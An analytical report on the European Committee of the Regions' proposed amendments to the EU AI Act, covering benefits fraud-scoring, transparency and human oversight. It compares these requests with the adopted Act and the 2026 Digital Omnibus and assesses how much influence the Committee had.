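The other defect is an inconsistency between two bans on manipulation. The Commission had proposed banning subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause physical or psychological harm. The Committee added other kinds of damage, including violations of fundamental rights, financial loss to consumers and harm to democracy, but did not add them to the neighbouring ban on exploiting people's age or disability. An AI system that uses subliminal techniques to make adults overspend would therefore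 be illegal, while one that exploits children's inexperience to make them overspend might not be. The EDPB and EDPS had criticised the harm requirement in both bans.

### Which systems count as high-risk

Amendment 31 changes the benefits entry in Annex III from systems that "evaluate" eligibility to systems that "evaluate and decide on" it. The Committee argued that the risk to residents lies in the decision, and that the "mere analytical and theoretical assessment" of a claim does not entail a high risk.

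This would probably take the fraud-scoring software off the list and lift the requirements on its data, documentation and human oversight. The objection is that an assessment can steer the decision. An official with 60 files to get through will look harder for fraud in one with a red flag. An official who ignores the flag will have to explain why if the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, so following the software is much easier to defend.

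Article 14 of the proposal required that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly where the system gives recommendations for human decisions. The Committee kept this passage, and its amendment 20 extended it to "all other forms of bias". If people rely too much on recommendations, it is hard to accept that software which only recommends is not high-risk.

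Suppliers would have an incentive to leave the last step to an official. Combined with amendment 17, the official's signature could put a fraud-scoring system outside the ban on scoring and keep it off the high-risk list.

The Committee wanted to exempt analytical tools, but its amended wording might not do so. A municipality that consults a score before deciding is arguably using the software "to evaluate and decide". The amendment also keeps the rest of the entry, which covers systems used to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. A supplier would have to cite the Committee's explanation to show that analytical tools are exempt.

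A better way to spare harmless software would have been an exclusion like the one for courts in the Commission's recital 40, which applied to "purely ancillary administrative activities" such as anonymising judgments. A similar exclusion for benefits offices could have exempted a tool that checks whether an application has all its attachments, but not one that ranks applicants by suspicion. VNG wanted benefit-fraud systems to stay covered by the rules.

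In recommendation 15, the Committee asked the Commission to consider "in greater depth" the high-risk classification of AI systems for public authorities. The footnote refers only to the entry on benefits, although the recommendation itself appears to cover all such systems. Given amendment 31, the Committee was most likely asking to narrow the benefits entry. Its press release blurred this by presenting election systems as part of the same request.

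Recommendation 10 deals with elections. In it, the Committee "wonders why" AI systems used in democratic processes are not on the high-risk list. Point 8 of Annex III had the heading "Administration of justice and democratic processes", but its only entry covered systems that assist judges. The Committee drafted no amendment to fill the gap, and its rewrite of Annex III stops at point 5. The Commission could have filled it later, since Article 7 of the proposal let it add systems within the existing areas if they posed a comparable risk.

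The Committee lengthened the high-risk list in one place, adding telecommunications, water and internet infrastructure to the entry on critical infrastructure, which already included water supply. The entry covers only safety components, so it would apply to AI that keeps a telephone exchange from failing but not to the operator's billing software. On migration, amendment 5 changes "appropriate" to "necessary" in the text on classifying AI lie detectors and similar tools as high-risk. This changes no duty, and the EDPB and EDPS wanted lie detectors prohibited.

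Others asked for a longer list of high-risk systems. The Living-in.eu slides record that Eurocities found Annex III "still quite limited" and suggested adding healthcare, while the EDPB and EDPS said it omitted systems that set insurance premiums or assess medical treatments.

### Information and human involvement

The proposal required that instructions and information go to the "user", which was the town hall. The EDPB and EDPS called the omission of affected individuals a "blind spot" and urged lawmakers to write these people's rights and remedies into the law. On information, the Committee asked in recommendation 11 that individuals get the same transparency as users, and its amendment 6 makes a similar request in a recital.

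Amendment 19, the binding version, splits Article 13 into a part for users and a new part, 13b, for people affected. Under 13b, people "for whom a high-risk AI system is intended to be used" must be told about its use in a form they can easily find and understand. This wording is awkward for benefits software, which a municipality uses for its caseworkers and on its claimants. The Committee's explanation makes clear that it meant anyone the system could affect.

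Article 13b also does not specify who must inform people. Article 13 is one of the requirements for providers, but a software company has no contact with benefit claimants. The benefits office does, and could add a sentence to its letters.

The part for users may have been more useful to claimants, because it would make the instructions for high-risk systems public. These instructions had to state how accurate a system is, how it performs on the groups it is meant for, and when it may put fundamental rights at risk. Even if claimants never read them, journalists or anti-discrimination offices could. The Committee also wanted an explanation in the country's language and details of how the developer tuned the model and prevented overfitting, which is when a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new cases. The Committee did not address the risk that publishing the instructions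 for a fraud detection system would help people avoid detection.

Claimants cannot learn why a municipality rejected them, or where to complain, just from knowing that it uses an AI system. The EESC asked for a complaints and redress mechanism for people and organisations harmed by any AI system. The Committee proposed no equivalent amendment, but in recommendation 9 it welcomed the Commission's consultation on liability rules and expected the rules to provide redress for consumers.

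The proposal required that people be told when they were interacting with a chatbot or similar AI system, unless this was obvious from the circumstances. Amendments 11 and 25 delete this exception because the Committee did not want the duty to depend on how someone interprets a situation. For example, an 85-year-old phoning the town hall may not realise that she is talking to an AI system, even if its developer thinks it is obvious. Deleting the exception would also lead to some unnecessary notices, for instance on a robot that already identifies itself as one. Although the Committee wrote that there should be no exceptions, amendment 25 keeps the one for systems that the law authorises for detecting crime.

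Amendment 25 also provides that interacting with an AI system must not limit people's options or legal position. For example, if a municipal chatbot fails to mention a hardship payment, residents should still be able to apply for it. How far this provision applies beyond such cases is unclear.

Amendment 21 requires human intervention and a "diligent decision-making process" whenever an AI system decides on benefits or credit. Data protection law already gave people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, but with exceptions, whereas amendment 21 has none. It does not specify whether someone must check every decision beforehand or only those a claimant objects to. A large benefits office would need many more staff to check every decision. The EESC went further and wanted the law to reserve certain decisions for humans.

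Amendment 7, one of two on discrimination, is a recital saying that providers should refrain from measures that promote unjustified discrimination, because unlawful discrimination "originates in human action". This reasoning leaves out a common problem, which is discrimination that no one at the provider promoted. For example, a fraud model trained on past investigations can learn to flag the neighbourhoods that investigators visited most.

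Amendment 22 handles this better. It would require the provider's quality management system to include measures to prevent unjustified discrimination and an explanation of how the provider took ethical issues into account in the design. Preventing discrimination includes looking for patterns that nobody intended. But the amendment sets no test, such as a maximum difference in error rates between groups, so the provider would largely decide for itself what was enough. It would also apply only to high-risk systems, and under amendment 31 a fraud-scoring system that leaves the decision to an official might no longer count as high-risk.

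## What became of the requests, 2022 to 2026

The opinion appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 28 February 2022, almost three months after the vote. Steffi Tran summarised it for a law firm's newsletter, highlighting the amendments on the definition of AI, subliminal techniques and human intervention, none of which concerned local authorities. Tran expected the recommendations to have effects beyond Europe.

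The Committee's own account of the opinion's impact is modest. In its factsheet, the Committee cited the rapporteur of the European Parliament's special committee on AI, who had said that European success depended on digital infrastructure and AI skills. The Committee considered this in line with its own work. This is weak evidence of influence, because the special committee was writing a general report on AI policy while other parliamentary committees negotiated the Act, and none of Rink's 31 amendments deals with broadband or schooling. The factsheet mentions no reply from the Commission. In it, the Committee also acknowledged that "work still needs to be done" before the law explicitly allowed regions and cities to take part in monitoring AI systems.

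### What the Act contains

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The table compares the Committee's main requests with the text lawmakers adopted that year.

| Request | The Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations to AI Board meetings for local and regional authorities | Article 65 lets the Board invite other national and EU authorities, bodies or experts | Not met |
| Supervisory tasks for them where the member state sees fit | Article 70 lets governments divide the tasks among several authorities, without naming local ones | Partly met |
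| The right to draw up codes of conduct | Article 95 extends this to deployers, which includes municipalities that use AI | Met |
| Consultation before the police use live facial recognition | Article 5 requires notice of each use to the market surveillance and data protection authorities only | Not met |
| A ban on general social scoring without proof of harm | Article 5 keeps both of the Commission's conditions | Not met |
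| Election systems on the high-risk list | Annex III covers systems meant to influence votes, but not vote counting | Partly met |
| Telecommunications and internet infrastructure on the list | Annex III covers safety components of "critical digital infrastructure" | Met |
| Benefits software on the list only if it also decides | Annex III still covers software that evaluates eligibility | Not met |
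| Information for people affected | Article 26(11) makes deployers inform people when a listed system makes or assists decisions about them | Met |
| An ethical assessment by every user of a high-risk system | Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies and some companies | Partly met |
| Human intervention in every AI decision on benefits or credit | Article 26 requires human oversight; Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation | Not met |
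| Notice of every interaction with an AI system, even an obvious one | Article 50 keeps the exception for obvious cases | Not met |
| A public declaration of conformity and a summary of the assessment | A public EU database holds the declaration, but no summary | Partly met |
| Clear criteria for joining a sandbox | Article 58 requires the Commission to set common principles on eligibility and selection | Met |
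| Court actions by consumer organisations | Article 110 adds the Act to the directive on representative actions | Met |

The Act mentions local authorities but gives them few powers. Article 57 allows regional and local sandboxes, and Article 96 requires the Commission to pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities when it writes guidelines. Neither provision entitles a municipality to a say in supervision. On gender balance, the Act requires fair representation on its scientific panel, whose members the Commission selects. It sets no such requirement for the Board, to which each government sends one member.

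Part of what the Committee requested on the declaration of conformity was already in the Commission's proposal, which required providers of most Annex III systems to put the declaration and the instructions for use into a public database.

The Committee's draft did not specify who must inform the people affected. Article 26(11) of the Act gives this duty to the deployer, so a benefits office, for example, has to tell claimants.

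The impact assessment in Article 27 is narrower than the Committee's ethical assessment but has stricter reporting requirements. A municipality must describe how it will use the system, which groups it could affect, what could harm them, who oversees the system and what happens if something goes wrong. It does not have to list or weigh its values. But it must send the results to the market surveillance authority, and a summary goes into the EU database, neither of which the Committee had required.

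Article 27 also reduces duplicated work when 200 buyers have to assess the same software. In similar cases, a municipality may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider carried out. But a town that copies the provider's assessment is again letting the provider decide what matters locally.

The lawmakers made the exception to the chatbot notice more precise. No notice is required if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI system. An 85-year-old phoning the town hall may not fit that description. Under a recital, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also meant for them. This helps such a caller somewhat, but is less certain than a notice in every case.

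The Act does not require police to consult local authorities before using live facial recognition. Article 5 lets member states pass stricter laws on such systems, so a national parliament could still add the Committee's consultation requirement, but local authorities that want it have to lobby their national government.

### The definition of AI and the ban on scoring

The final definition of an AI system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 57* reproduces in its notes, covers a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The definition does not list techniques or mention social practices, identity or culture.

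This achieves the Committee's aim of a definition that does not go out of date, but the lawmakers used a general test instead of the open list the Committee wanted. For the company selling software that predicts burst water pipes, the test is now whether the software infers its predictions, as a model trained on past bursts does. A program that flags every iron pipe older than 50 years would probably fall outside the definition, because a recital excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

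The social scoring ban is wider than the one in the Commission's draft. It no longer refers to "trustworthiness", so the supplier of a fraud score can't escape the ban by arguing that the score measures something else. It now covers private companies, and it covers groups as well as individuals, so scoring whole streets is no longer an obvious way around it. The Committee had also tried to close that gap.

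The ban still applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context. It therefore does not cover a municipality that rates all its residents but has not yet acted on the ratings, whereas amendment 17 would have stopped it. For ordinary fraud scoring, the Act protects claimants better than the amendment, because an official's signature does not make an unjustified suspension legal.

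### Preparatory tools and the profiling rule

The lawmakers rejected the Committee's change to the benefits entry but adopted something close to its reasoning elsewhere. Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must also fit one of four descriptions:

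- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment

Software that checks whether a benefits application has all its attachments should qualify. The Committee had similarly argued that merely analysing a claim does not entail a high risk.

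A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so the exemption cannot apply to it. Profiling means automatically evaluating aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour, as a fraud score does. Such a score therefore stays high-risk even if an official makes every decision, whereas under amendment 31 the supplier could have argued that it was only an analytical tool. The Act exempts the harmless software the Committee seems to have had in mind, but not the software most likely to influence a caseworker's decisions.

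Some tools will be hard to classify. A tool that copies income figures from payslips into a form is probably only preparing the assessment, but if it also estimates whether the claimant is hiding income, it is profiling. The provider is the first to decide which applies, and has an obvious interest in the answer.

### Whether the Committee made a difference

Several of the matches more likely came from the Parliament or the Council than from the Committee. The Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 included the entry on influencing elections, the rights impact assessment, the actions by consumer organisations and the regional and local sandboxes. The Council's position of December 2022 added critical digital infrastructure.

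Rink may still have persuaded someone. According to the European Committee of the Regions, he raised its concerns in all his contacts with the other institutions. But many organisations wanted more transparency and a longer high-risk list, so the lawmakers could easily have reached these results without him.

Requests that came mainly from local government are a better test of the opinion's influence, because fewer other groups were making them. The Committee wanted local authorities to be able to attend Board meetings, share in the Board's exchange of expertise and have a say before the police used live facial recognition. The Act contains none of these. This suggests that the opinion had little effect on the points that mattered most to the Committee, although legislators may still have considered them.

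The political scientists Christoph Hönnige and Diana Panke concluded in 2013 that the Committee of the Regions and the EESC sometimes influence EU policy, and are more likely to when they deliver good opinions quickly. The Committee voted a year before the Council settled its position and a year and a half before the Parliament did, so lateness is not a good explanation for the failures here.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

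Lateness was a problem the next time, with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. In February 2026 the secretariat of the Council of the European Union again noted that consulting the Committee was optional, but thought it appropriate because the Committee had given an opinion on the original Act. It suggested 8 May as the deadline.

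The Committee adopted its opinion on 7 May, one day early. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, the negotiators reached their deal the same day, while Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* dates the negotiations to 6 May. On either date, the final opinion came too late to shape the main compromise, though the negotiators may have known of earlier drafts. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records the Parliament's vote on 16 June. The published law cites the Committee's opinion in its preamble.

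The law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly gives municipalities and their suppliers more time.

| Provision | Previous date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as benefits software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
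| At least one sandbox in operation in each member state, alone or shared | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. Claimants are among those disadvantaged, because the postponed chapter includes the duty to inform them and the rights impact assessment.

Some claimants will wait even longer. If a municipality is using benefits software before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once the software's design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this grace period ends on 2 August 2030. Copies sold after the 2027 cut-off can also qualify for the grace period if the same model was on the market before then and its design stays the same. This gives suppliers some reason to release a product before the cut-off and avoid changing its design.

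Other changes help municipalities more directly. VNG had feared that a town could accidentally become the provider of high-risk software it had bought by retraining it heavily. If that happens, the original supplier must now give the town enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and provide access for testing. The supplier risks a fine if it refuses. A town is just as likely to become a provider by accident and must still take on the provider's duties, but the supplier's help makes those duties easier to meet.

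The Commission's guidelines must now also cover deployers' duties. Municipalities may reuse parts of the assessment they make under data protection law for the impact assessment, and the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, will supply a questionnaire for it.

A municipality may also process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias in a high-risk system. It must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Processing such data could reveal whether a fraud score flags one ethnic group more often than others, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU only permitted it and did not require it.

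The lawmakers also shortened the public record for systems that use the Article 6(3) exemption. Providers must still register these systems and document their assessment, which authorities can request, but they no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons. A journalist who doubts that a benefits tool is "preparatory" now has less public information to work with. This is hard to reconcile with the Committee's wish for assessments that the public can check.

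### Who can run a local sandbox

The Committee did not ask for local sandboxes in 2021, but they are now one of the clearest opportunities the Act gives cities. Under the amended rules, given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, member states must ensure that these sandboxes have sufficient resources. Companies that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from administrative fines under the Act, but remain liable for damage to others. They also receive a report that they can use in the conformity assessment.

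Under the Act's definition, a "competent authority" sets up a sandbox, so a city that wanted to make a neighbourhood a sandbox would need that status or a partner that has it. Sandboxes serve providers and prospective providers, so a town that only buys software would have to join a supplier's application, which Article 58 allows.

Article 60 gives living labs another legal framework by letting providers test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, together with the organisations that will use them. It does not settle the Committee's question of who the provider is when a city, a university and a company build the system together.

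The Commission must set the detailed rules for sandboxes. The Omnibus requires these rules to also cover how sandboxes are governed, including the role of data protection authorities and coordination between the national and EU levels, but it did not guarantee local government a role.

### The Committee's later opinions

After the Act's adoption, the Committee shifted its focus from the law's wording to support for applying it. In *Challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2024), an opinion whose rapporteur was Alberto Cirio, president of the Piedmont region, the Committee welcomed the Act but warned that Europe's approach would be incomplete without guidelines for regional and local governments and a training programme. It also wanted to maximise AI's benefits "rather than focusing exclusively on risk prevention", while keeping human supervision and accountability.

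Cirio was also the rapporteur for a December 2025 opinion on the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan. In it, the European Committee of the Regions (2026) asked for the Act's service desks, which answer questions about compliance, to treat local administrations as a priority group and to operate in every EU language. This resembles the advice service that Rink requested in 2021. The Committee also asked again for a role in monitoring, now partly through its own network for consulting local authorities, and for dedicated urban sandboxes. It no longer asked for invitations to the AI Board or for consultation before police use of facial recognition.

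The 2025 opinion is more practical than Rink's about purchased software. The Committee called for minimum contract terms in public procurement, including transparency about how a model was trained, enforceable data ownership and a right to independent audits. A municipality could use these terms to check how benefits software applies the municipality's policy on claimants with debts. The Committee also wanted a European certification system for AI tools in public administrations. This could reduce the checking each town has to do, but it might add a second procedure to the Act's conformity assessment.

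The demand is for help with a technology that most local administrations had barely adopted. In a study the Committee cited, 86% of local and regional representatives reported only unsystematic use by individual employees, partial use in some departments, or limited pilots.

By May 2026 administrative burden had become a central theme. The rapporteur for the opinion covering the Omnibus was Pehr Granfalk, a municipal councillor from Solna in Sweden. According to EPP-CoR, the Committee's centre-right group, he praised the Omnibus on his appointment for clearer rules and lighter burdens on smaller companies. The Committee stated in its factsheet *Vereinfachung im digitalen Bereich und Strategie für eine Europäische Datenunion* that overlapping rules effectively prevent smaller municipalities from improving services with AI. In 2021 it had said only that administrative burden "can hinder" them,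 and had proposed an ethical assessment that would have added to that burden.

The change of rapporteur may explain some of this, since Rink was a social democrat and Cirio and Granfalk belong to the centre-right. Experience with EU digital law may be another reason, but the high-risk duties cannot be the main one because they had not yet begun to apply.

*Regions and cities call for clearer EU digital rules*, the European Committee of the Regions' press release on Granfalk's opinion, lists standard templates, model contracts, training and a dedicated AI fund among the Committee's requests. The Committee saw benefits in sandboxes but warned that overly complex requirements could defeat their purpose. It also criticised the lack of an adequate impact assessment for the current proposals.
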